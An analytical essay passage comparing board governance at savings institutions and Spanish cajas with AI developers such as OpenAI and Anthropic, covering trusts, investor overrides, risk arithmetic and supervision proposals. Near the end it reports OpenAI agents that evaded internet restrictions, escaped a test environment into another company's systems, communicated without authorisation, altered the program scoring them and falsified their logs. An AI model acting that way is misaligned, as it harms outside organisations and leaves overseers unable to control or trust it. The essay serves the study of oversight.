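Balla and colleagues repeated the comparison for the next housing crisis, using 1,160 thrifts with less than $10 billion in assets. Between 2007 and 2013, 2.3 percent of the mutuals failed, compared with 11.5 percent of the stock thrifts. Adjusting for capital, lending, local economic shocks and other features shrank the difference but didn't remove it. They estimate that turning all the mutuals into stock thrifts would have raised an otherwise average thrift's chance of failure by 1.9 percentage points, from about 2.5 percent.

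Construction loans were the only type of lending that predicted failure. From 2001 to 2006, mutuals increased these loans as a share of assets by about 1.8 percentage points less than stock thrifts. Mutuals also grew more slowly, used fewer deposits from brokers and had safer Z-scores. But 221 of the 1,344 thrifts in this earlier sample disappeared before the end of 2006, mostly through acquisitions. When Balla and colleagues adjusted for the missing thrifts, the results for construction lending and growth held, but the difference in Z-scores was no longer distinguishable from zero.

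This evidence comes from a different boom but still has the selection problem. The number of mutuals fell from 3,856 in 1974 to 979 in 1995, according to Crofton and colleagues. By then, the managers who most wanted to expand had been able to convert for decades, so those still running mutuals may have been unusually cautious.

### The price of caution

Mutuals traditionally had to build capital from their own profits. If the thrift in the earlier example lost half of its $6 million in capital and then earned 0.5 percent a year on its assets, it would need about six years to recover. A stock thrift could try to sell new shares. In 1977 the government's audit office suggested letting mutual savings and loans count certain bonds as capital, provided that bondholders were paid only after depositors if the thrift failed. The regulator refused and encouraged conversions instead.

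This weakness may explain some of the caution. A manager who can't replace lost capital has to be careful even if she likes risk, and Balla and colleagues note that mutuals tend to hold more capital for this reason. Since 1987 a mutual has been able to sell a minority of its shares through a holding company that its depositors still control. Balla and colleagues found 67 such thrifts in 2006, and only one of them later failed. The typical thrift in this group had more in construction loans than the typical mutual but less than the typical stock thrift.

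Another drawback of mutuals is that their managers are entrenched, because they never face the threat of a takeover. Regulations protected newly converted thrifts from takeover for a time, and *The effect of changes in ownership structure on performance* found that their share-price performance improved significantly once the protection expired. However, managers' shareholdings also rose when the protection ended, so the improvement may have come partly from better incentives.

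The evidence that mutuals control their costs badly is weaker. Hermalin and Wallace found that stock thrifts were more efficient than mutuals in the same lines of business, but Mester's *Efficiency in the savings and loan industry* found that they were less efficient on average in 1991. An earlier study by Mester found that Californian mutuals had an inefficient mix of products in 1982. Mutuals may have improved as competition increased, or the weakest may have failed or converted by 1991.

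### Why the cajas were different

The cajas also had no shareholders and couldn't sell ordinary shares, so neither fact is enough to make a bank cautious. The clearest difference is who could dismiss the managers. Almost nobody could dismiss a mutual thrift's managers while the thrift remained sound, so they could keep their jobs by avoiding large losses. The head of a caja also needed the support of regional politicians, who often wanted more local lending, so he could lose his job sooner by refusing a risky loan than by making it.

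Regulation helped too. The cajas could lend heavily to developers, while most American thrifts had to concentrate on home loans, and home lending did not predict failure among small thrifts after 2006. Stock thrifts had to follow the same rules, so the rules can't explain why mutuals were safer. But the rules probably kept a mutual with an ambitious manager from becoming as exposed as the worst cajas. The thrifts in the 2006 sample were also much smaller than the cajas, and the two countries had different property booms, so it is impossible to say how much of the contrast came from politicians on the board.

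## How AI developers' boards are composed and what is claimed for them

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, raise money from shareholders who want a profit, but a nonprofit or a trust chooses most of their directors and is supposed to keep the public's interests in view. This differs from the Spanish cajas, whose heads had to please regional politicians, and from mutual thrifts, whose managers had to please almost nobody. Both AI developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

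### Who elects the directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic tries to ensure that they have no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors. The trust owns one share of a special class, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

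In early October 2026 the trust's appointees did not hold that majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one vacant. Chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative held the three seats that the trust had no right to fill. If the board split three to three, the chief executive had the casting vote.

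Anthropic set out a new structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to prepare for a stock market listing. The trust keeps its right to elect most of the board. The seven founders get one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Selling more ordinary shares to the public does not reduce the founders' 50.1 percent.

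The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It also can't dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so trustees who wanted to remove him would have to elect directors willing to do so.

The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual independence requirements. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that nominates directors. Once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing the board will take longer.

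Investors have been able to override the trust since the beginning. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a safeguard that requires a supermajority of stockholders, with a threshold that rises over time as the technology becomes more powerful. The exact terms are hard to check. As loops notes, the company's charter does not let anyone abolish the trust's share without the trust's consent, so the override is presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

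Anthropic's listing may also change who can override the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside investors would have at most 49.9 percent of the general votes, so they could not override the trust alone if that required a supermajority.

At OpenAI the nonprofit has more power and investors have less. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a post on the same Harvard forum, Fried and Reiter (2026) explain that the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also block the company's actions on safety and security, and the company's directors must ignore investors' interests on those subjects. Investors cannot remove the Foundation's directors, who are self-appointed.

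However, the Foundation and the company are not very separate. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A director who has approved a product at the company may find it awkward to block that product at the Foundation.

OpenAI has since added financial expertise to its board. In July 2026 it appointed two heads of banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public, and its president, Greg Brockman, thought it could be ready to do so in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*). The appointments make sense for such a company, but they add little knowledge of how an AI system might go wrong.

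Meta also builds advanced AI. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes and let him decide who sits on the board that is supposed to supervise him. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with Meta's, but Anthropic's founders cannot elect a majority of their board.

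| | OpenAI | Anthropic, as planned for its listing | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects most directors | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Zuckerberg |
| Who elects the others | OpenAI Foundation | Normally the founders | Zuckerberg |
| Who can override them | No one among the investors | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | No one among the other shareholders |

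### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The only public test of such a board against investors and staff came in 2023, before OpenAI adopted its present structure. At the time, the directors of a nonprofit controlled a subsidiary in which investors held equity but had no vote in choosing those directors. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Three of the four were outsiders and the fourth was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

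The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, and nobody could vote them out. But about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many employees were paid partly in equity, which would have been worth little if most of the staff had left. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

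Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly for safety reasons but achieved the opposite. Investors almost lost everything, and some people known for caution, including Sutskever, later left to start rival companies. Their departures may have made OpenAI less safe, although it is hard to know what they would have changed if they had stayed.

The directors' motive is also in dispute. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. If so, the episode is a poor guide to what directors would do with evidence that a particular system was dangerous. Staff might also have reacted differently to such evidence than to a brief statement about candour.

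It does show that a board's formal power has little effect if the staff will not accept its decision. A bank's shareholders can replace a manager who leaves, and they still own the loans. An AI developer would likewise keep its models and computers if staff left, but it also needs a small number of researchers whom competitors are eager to hire.

### Doing too little and doing too much

Critics usually worry that directors without a financial stake will give way to people who have one. Soon after Altman's return, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that unusual board structures only weakly restrain the profit motive.

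Others call the problem "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10 because it spends heavily on safety. A bidder who could raise their value to $12 by stopping the spending offers $11. An investor with 100 shares gains $100 by selling, and her sale will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so she may sell even though she would have voted to keep the spending. If enough investors do the same, the company changes hands and the spending stops, even though most of its former owners wanted it to continue. A 2025 Harvard Law Review note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

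Anthropic's share classes should prevent this kind of takeover, because a bidder who bought every ordinary share would still not control the board. They do not reduce pressure from competitors, staff or suppliers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and he interprets the filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Directors elected by the trust will have to find the money for those commitments, as any other directors would.

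Fried and Reiter agree that such directors may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They use the term "mission guardians" for people who appoint themselves to protect a company's purpose and can overrule investors. Because guardians don't answer to investors or gain from success, nothing stops them from taking a step that hurts both investors and the mission.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their holdings in Unilever, and Unilever and the directors went to court. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors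 and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had wanted to end those sales, but their decision led to an arrangement that was harder to reverse.

Fried and Reiter call the danger of such an outcome "Ben & Jerry's risk". They think Anthropic is much less exposed to it than OpenAI because of the investors' override, which they call a "kill switch". Trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will be slower to provoke a fight, and investors can end any fight that starts.

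The argument is a useful correction, but it rests on two cases. Fried and Reiter also report that Unilever lost billions in market value and that its chief executive resigned, but his failed bid for another company's consumer health business in the same period had also angered investors. The 2023 events at OpenAI are not clearly a failure caused by too much insulation, since investors had no kill switch and still got what they wanted within a week.

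The kill switch also weakens trustees most in the cases for which Anthropic created the trust. Investors would have little reason to remove trustees who objected to a small, unprofitable project, but the most reason to remove trustees who objected to the release of a very profitable but dangerous system. Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic's October filing, and if the founders and employees now hold the switch, it will protect outside investors less than Fried and Reiter assumed.

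### Expertise, committees and auditors

Other proposals leave the election of directors unchanged and try to improve what directors know. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks companies have pursued independence at the expense of expertise. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he cites figures showing that the chief executive is the only director who isn't independent at 65 percent of S&P 500 companies. Independent directors are 63 years old on average, and few still run a business. They may hesitate to admit that they don't understand a new technology.

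Strine's example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron claimed to have protected itself against losses by making deals with entities it had funded mostly with its own shares. If Enron's share price fell, the protection would lose its value just when the company needed it. Directors would have seen the flaw if they had insisted on a plain explanation.

He suggests that directors watch the company's AI system at work and ask how the company uses it to make money. He would also move oversight of the main business risks from the audit committee, whose members are chosen for their accounting knowledge, to a committee with expertise in the industry. Anthropic has a committee of roughly this kind for safety and risk. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The drug industry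 has long experience of testing dangerous products, but neither man made his career in AI.

Strine does not expect boards alone to prevent harms like those from tobacco and asbestos, so he wants outside regulation too. At first, he would also hold companies strictly liable, which means they would pay for the harm their AI does even if they were not careless.

To keep directors better informed, Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team inside the company that reports to the board and is independent of senior management. He relies on a model common in banking, which divides the work into three "lines":

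- The people who build and sell the product manage its risks.
- Specialists in risk advise them and challenge their decisions.
- Internal auditors check whether the first two groups are doing their jobs, and tell the board.

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Engineers run the tests and risk specialists review the results. An internal auditor would pick several models, check that each was tested before staff began using it, and report any gaps to the directors without needing the chief executive's approval first. This would give directors the separate source of information they lack in Adams and Ferreira's model. Employees could also take their concerns to the auditors.

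Schuett acknowledges that audits slow the company down, that managers can win the auditors over, and that auditors may not recognise a bad practice when the field has few settled practices. He cites research linking internal audit to better controls and less fraud, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

Few developers had described anything like this by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest on risk governance, with 49 percent. OpenAI scored 35 percent, Meta 15 percent and Google DeepMind 12 percent, and the median was 20 percent.

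Only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, described a management committee dedicated to risk. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI scored 90 percent for having a group that reviews dangerous capabilities and advises its leaders. Most companies also explained how they decide whether to release a model, but they mostly lacked someone with the standing to challenge that decision.

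These scores measure companies' written policies, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a company may do more or less than it has written. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a framework that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that addresses some of these gaps. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its value will depend on details such as whether the committee can stop a release or only receives reports, and whether the auditor can publish findings the company dislikes. None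 of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

### Directors and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of the company's latest models. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. That month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

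The Foundation's safety committee has the power to impose decisions like these, but executives can make them too, and may have had commercial and legal reasons to do so after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A pause announced in the company's name doesn't show whether directors ordered it, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Without an account of what the committee knew and decided, the pauses aren't evidence that OpenAI's board restrains its managers, or that it fails to.

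## What the corporate evidence implies for AI developers

Several writers have looked to other industries for ways to govern AI developers. Schuett advises developers to follow existing best practices in risk governance rather than invent their own, and the research agenda *Corporate governance for frontier AI labs* names finance among the industries whose lessons developers should adapt. Two papers compare AI developers with banks. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, to the AI systems that developers use internally. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask what an AI developer would look like if an outsider had a bank supervisor's powers over it.

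Both papers focus more on supervision than on who sits on the board. Any prediction here about directors that isn't attributed to an author is a new inference from research on banks and other companies. These predictions would be hard to test because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI.

### Whose losses the directors count

Suppose, purely hypothetically, that an AI developer worth $1 trillion can gain $50 billion by releasing a system before it has finished testing it. The early release has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. That figure includes the entire value of the company. The average results, in billions of dollars, are

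shareholders: 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ +40

society: 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 100,000 ≈ −950

A board loyal to shareholders would approve the release, as it would at any chance of catastrophe below about 4.8 percent. Society as a whole, shareholders included, should refuse at anything above about 0.05 percent. Making the directors more independent of management changes neither figure. Expertise doesn't change them either, since a director who knew the exact odds would still vote yes. The example leaves out benefits to customers, but these would have to reach about $960 billion to make the release worthwhile for society.

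The company in this example has no debts, so the main remedy for risk-shifting at banks would do little. If shareholders put in another $1 trillion of equity, they would still gain about $30 billion on average. They would refuse only if they had almost $5 trillion to lose. Other changes would have more effect:

| Change to the example | Shareholders' average result |
|---|---|
| None | +$40 billion |
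| The law protects the company from any loss | +$50 billion |
| Shareholders can keep only $5 billion of the gain | −$5 billion |
| Shareholders would lose another $9 trillion of their own wealth | −$50 billion |
| The company must insure the other $99 trillion at a fair price | −$950 billion |

Some proposals would weaken shareholders' incentive to limit risk. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised by government, certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their systems. This protection is narrower than the protection in the table, but it still reduces what shareholders stand to lose. The proposal would make people safer only if the certifiers prevented more harm than the weaker incentive caused.

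OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that caps work, because large technology companies often invest to get early access to a technology or to find customers for their own products. A profit cap doesn't limit those benefits. Weiss adds that investors with capped gains have less reason to support spending that pays off later, as safety work often does.

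Strine suggests making shareholders pay for harm that the company cannot cover, which would put more of their own wealth at risk. Becht and colleagues describe a narrower plan for banks, proposed by Charles Goodhart and Rosa Lastra, that would put extra liability on insiders such as executives, directors and activist shareholders with board seats. Directors could not pay for a $100 trillion catastrophe, but the risk of losing their homes might change how they vote.

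Investors who own shares in thousands of companies already stand to lose more than the developer is worth. However, Becht and colleagues note that fund managers' incentives differ from those of the people whose money they manage.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* raises the idea of compulsory insurance. It could work for moderate harms, but no insurer has $99 trillion to cover larger ones.

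The arithmetic shows what shareholders would want under these assumptions, and this part of the corporate research applies most reliably to AI developers. How a real board would vote is less certain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider the public. Weiss points out that directors of ordinary Delaware companies also have wide freedom to put safety first, because courts rarely question a decision that could plausibly help shareholders in the long run. A director at almost any developer could therefore lawfully vote no, but she may lose her seat if the people who appointed her wanted her to vote yes.

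### Debts, shared danger and supervision

AI developers have no insured depositors, but they have large spending commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments higher. These are agreements to buy computing power over many years, not loans.

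Fixed commitments can still create the same temptation as debt. Suppose a developer expects to earn $520 billion from its current products and owes suppliers $500 billion. It can start a training programme that is equally likely to add $100 billion or lose $150 billion. The shareholders' stake would rise from $20 billion to $60 billion on average, while the suppliers would lose $65 billion on average. Unlike insured depositors, suppliers have good reason to watch for this and to ask for payment in advance. Risk-shifting is therefore probably weaker at AI developers than at banks while the developers' revenue is growing quickly, but it could become a serious problem if growth falls short of expectations.

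An AI catastrophe could kill the developer's directors, whereas a bank's directors usually survive its failure with their health and most of their savings. If a director owns $20 million of shares in the $1 trillion developer, the early release earns her about $790,000 on average, and many people would refuse a 1 percent chance of death for that much money. This is a reason to expect more caution from an AI developer's directors than from a bank's.

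Competition weakens that reason. If a rival will run a separate 1 percent risk whatever she decides, refusing only cuts the total from about 2 percent to 1 percent. If the danger comes from whichever company reaches a certain capability first, refusing may not reduce it at all. She may also greatly underestimate the risk.

Supervisors of AI developers also have no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. Mehta proposes three measures to fill the gap. One estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

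ECAR = C × A × R

where C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. The last two run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Imagine two models with the same training and autonomy. If one works throughout a company's software and scores 0.5 for reach, while the other sits in a sealed test environment and scores 0.01, the first counts as fifty times as dangerous.

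That could be a bad mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation left their test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mehta anticipates the problem and includes a minimum reach score for very capable models, but someone would have to choose its value.

Mehta's second measure counts the hours experts spend attacking a model to find its flaws, weighted by their independence and access. A thousand hours of independent testing through the public interface would count as 200, while 300 hours with full access to the model's workings would count as 300. The third measure is how consistently a model follows its safety rules under pressure. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and nobody has shown that any of the three measures predicts harm.

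Even good measures would not do everything that bank capital does. Hours of testing can reveal a danger, but unlike capital, they do not increase the amount shareholders could lose.

Outside supervision is also much weaker for AI developers than for banks. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor has three things the evaluators would lack: pay that does not depend on the bank, a known procedure for getting from a question to an order, and the power to act, for example by blocking a dividend. They found no developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

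Independent bank directors seem to have become more careful partly because they had to satisfy supervisors, and AI directors face little pressure of that kind so far. According to Mehta, neither of the American agencies best placed to collect reports of AI incidents can require them. European law imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general models, but it mostly doesn't cover tools that a company builds only for its own use. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI.

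### Technical directors and ambitious training

Weiss distinguishes two reasons why a company might release something dangerous. Its leaders may see the danger but care more about something else, or they may fail to see it. Outside directors committed to safety help when leaders have other priorities, but they may know less than the founders about how the systems work. Technical directors help the company recognize dangers but may do nothing about its leaders' priorities.

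Losses were larger at German public banks whose directors knew little about finance, but also at large American banks with more financial experts on their boards. By analogy, technical directors at an AI developer would probably reject a training run with a flaw that could ruin the model, because nobody gains from that. But they might support a run that was dangerous to outsiders if it promised a large advance, particularly if they had spent their careers trying to build such systems.

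Technical knowledge does not always make people optimistic, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing its safety methods, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. A board with several directors who shared that view might be very cautious. But companies choose their own experts, and a company that plans to expand quickly has little reason to choose the most worried ones.

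The studies of banks also disagreed partly because they defined experts differently, and "technical director" is just as vague. It could describe someone who has trained very large models, someone who defends networks against hackers or someone who designs safety tests. We therefore can't say with any confidence whether technical directors in general would make a developer safer.

There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that directors with industry experience monitored well when they sat on committees with clear tasks, such as checking the accounts. An AI developer could similarly ask its technical directors to confirm, before each large training run, that staff had completed every test the company had promised. This would reveal skipped tests but not whether the company had promised enough testing.

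### Steady results and unfinished checks

Close monitoring may make a company's earnings steadier, but steady earnings are weak evidence about AI hazards. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and an independent team, working on one model at a time, needs six months to check each. After two years the developer has built six models and the team has checked three, though revenue could have grown smoothly throughout.

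Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work "review debt". They want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long it took to check, and to decide in advance which checks they must finish before the next step. The ratio of the two times would give directors something more relevant to monitor than volatility, though Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat it as a measure of safety, because a review's length does not determine its quality.

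The July incident shows how late directors might learn of a problem. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised communication in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. Agents also altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. A bank's risk officer has to worry about traders who hide their positions, but an AI developer also has to worry about its product falsifying records. Its directors therefore need records from a separate system that the agents cannot change.

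The effect of monitoring on research is harder to predict. Independent boards moved American companies towards familiar technologies. At an AI developer, the familiar work may be training larger versions of existing models, while the unfamiliar work may include finding ways to understand and control them. A board that punished failed projects could reduce this safety research. But if the unfamiliar work were developing a new, untested kind of AI system, the same board might make the company safer. Data on patents and share prices at other companies cannot show which is more likely.

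The research is clearer that directors need sources of information other than the chief executive, who may say little about a project she expects them to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a written record of every important decision, including any objection and the response to it. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible, but only the supervisor would see the names of those who objected, so a junior engineer could object without risking her career.

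### Mutual thrifts, cajas and AI developers

Boards that did not answer to shareholders took less risk at American mutual thrifts but often failed badly at Spanish cajas. AI developers whose directors answer to a trust or a nonprofit resemble both kinds of institution in some ways. Anthropic's trustees should have no financial interest in the company, so they do not profit from risky bets as shareholders do. They also have no local voters or builders to please, unlike the politicians at the cajas.

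Unlike managers of a mutual thrift, founders and many employees of AI developers own shares, so a successful bet could make them rich. Also unlike thrifts, AI developers need huge sums of outside money, mainly for computing power, and no rule limits them to work as safe as home loans.

These needs give outsiders influence that does not depend on votes. Weiss argues that whoever supplies a start-up's money, computing power or knowledge can pressure its directors. Even directors whose aims match society's may give way if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's staff used this kind of power in 2023 when they threatened to leave.

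If the chief executive of a mutual thrift had postponed an important product for six months, hardly anyone would have objected. At a caja, regional politicians might have replaced him. At an AI developer, investors, suppliers and employees with shares could all object, so in this respect it is more like a caja than a thrift. It therefore seems fairly likely that removing shareholders' votes is not enough to make an AI developer cautious, but the comparison gives little basis for estimating whether removing them helps on average.

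### The case for board reform

Directors sometimes protect outsiders at their shareholders' expense. For example, banks with more independent boards raised more equity during the 2008 crisis. A similar board at an AI developer might accept a costly delay after a warning. But the bank directors were also trying to save their own banks, and they had months to act. Directors have less reason to respond to a danger that falls mainly on outsiders, and they may not have time to respond to one that develops quickly.

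Supervision could make such directors more useful. At banks that governments had rescued, more independent boards were associated with lower risk after the crisis than before it. AI developers would also need someone inside the company to act on a supervisor's concerns. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a concern go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

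The banks changed only after a disaster, and some AI disasters might allow no second attempt, but smaller incidents might prompt the same change earlier. Supervision can also begin without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their clearing house examine its members and expel those that failed.

The evidence for strong risk officers is also encouraging. Large American banks with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis had less tail risk during it. Most AI developers' published policies describe no comparable executive, and appointing one would cost little. But researchers detected no reduction in risk when American law required risk officers and committees, so the powers a risk officer has probably matter more than whether a company has one.

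Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an outside supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive, the power to stop a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents work outside a sealed environment. They also want proof that someone has used or tested this power. They consider the number of decisions changed after an objection more informative than the number of projects stopped, since frequent stops could mean either careful supervision or careless work beforehand.

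### The case against relying on boards

Better directors may not solve the main problem. In the $100 trillion example, honest, expert and fully independent directors all approve the release if they serve shareholders. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that ordinary for-profit companies seem poorly suited to restraining themselves when safety conflicts with profit. But a board can have a different objective. OpenAI's directors must already ignore investors' interests on safety and security. Their difficulty is more likely to be getting good information and making a refusal last.

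Competition is a more serious objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a developer that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Weiss adds that unusual structures may put off investors and staff. If careful developers shrink and careless ones take their customers, board reform could increase total risk. This objection matters less for dangers from a company's own systems, such as agents that escape during a test, because a board can reduce those whatever the company's rivals do.

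Formal improvements can also create false confidence. Becht and colleagues point out that Credit Suisse's directors presumably all passed the official test of fitness for their posts. At Silicon Valley Bank, none of the seven members of the risk committee had ever held a senior risk management job. An AI developer could set up a safety committee that met often but changed nothing, and politicians might then see less need to legislate.

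In Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), Roberto Tallarita says that good corporate governance can help in a "transitional phase" but that government must take on responsibility for AI safety. That seems right for harms much larger than a company, because only government can make every developer follow the same rule. But a law takes years to pass, and it may not cover tools that developers use only internally. Until a law applies, the board may be the only body with the legal power to overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead.
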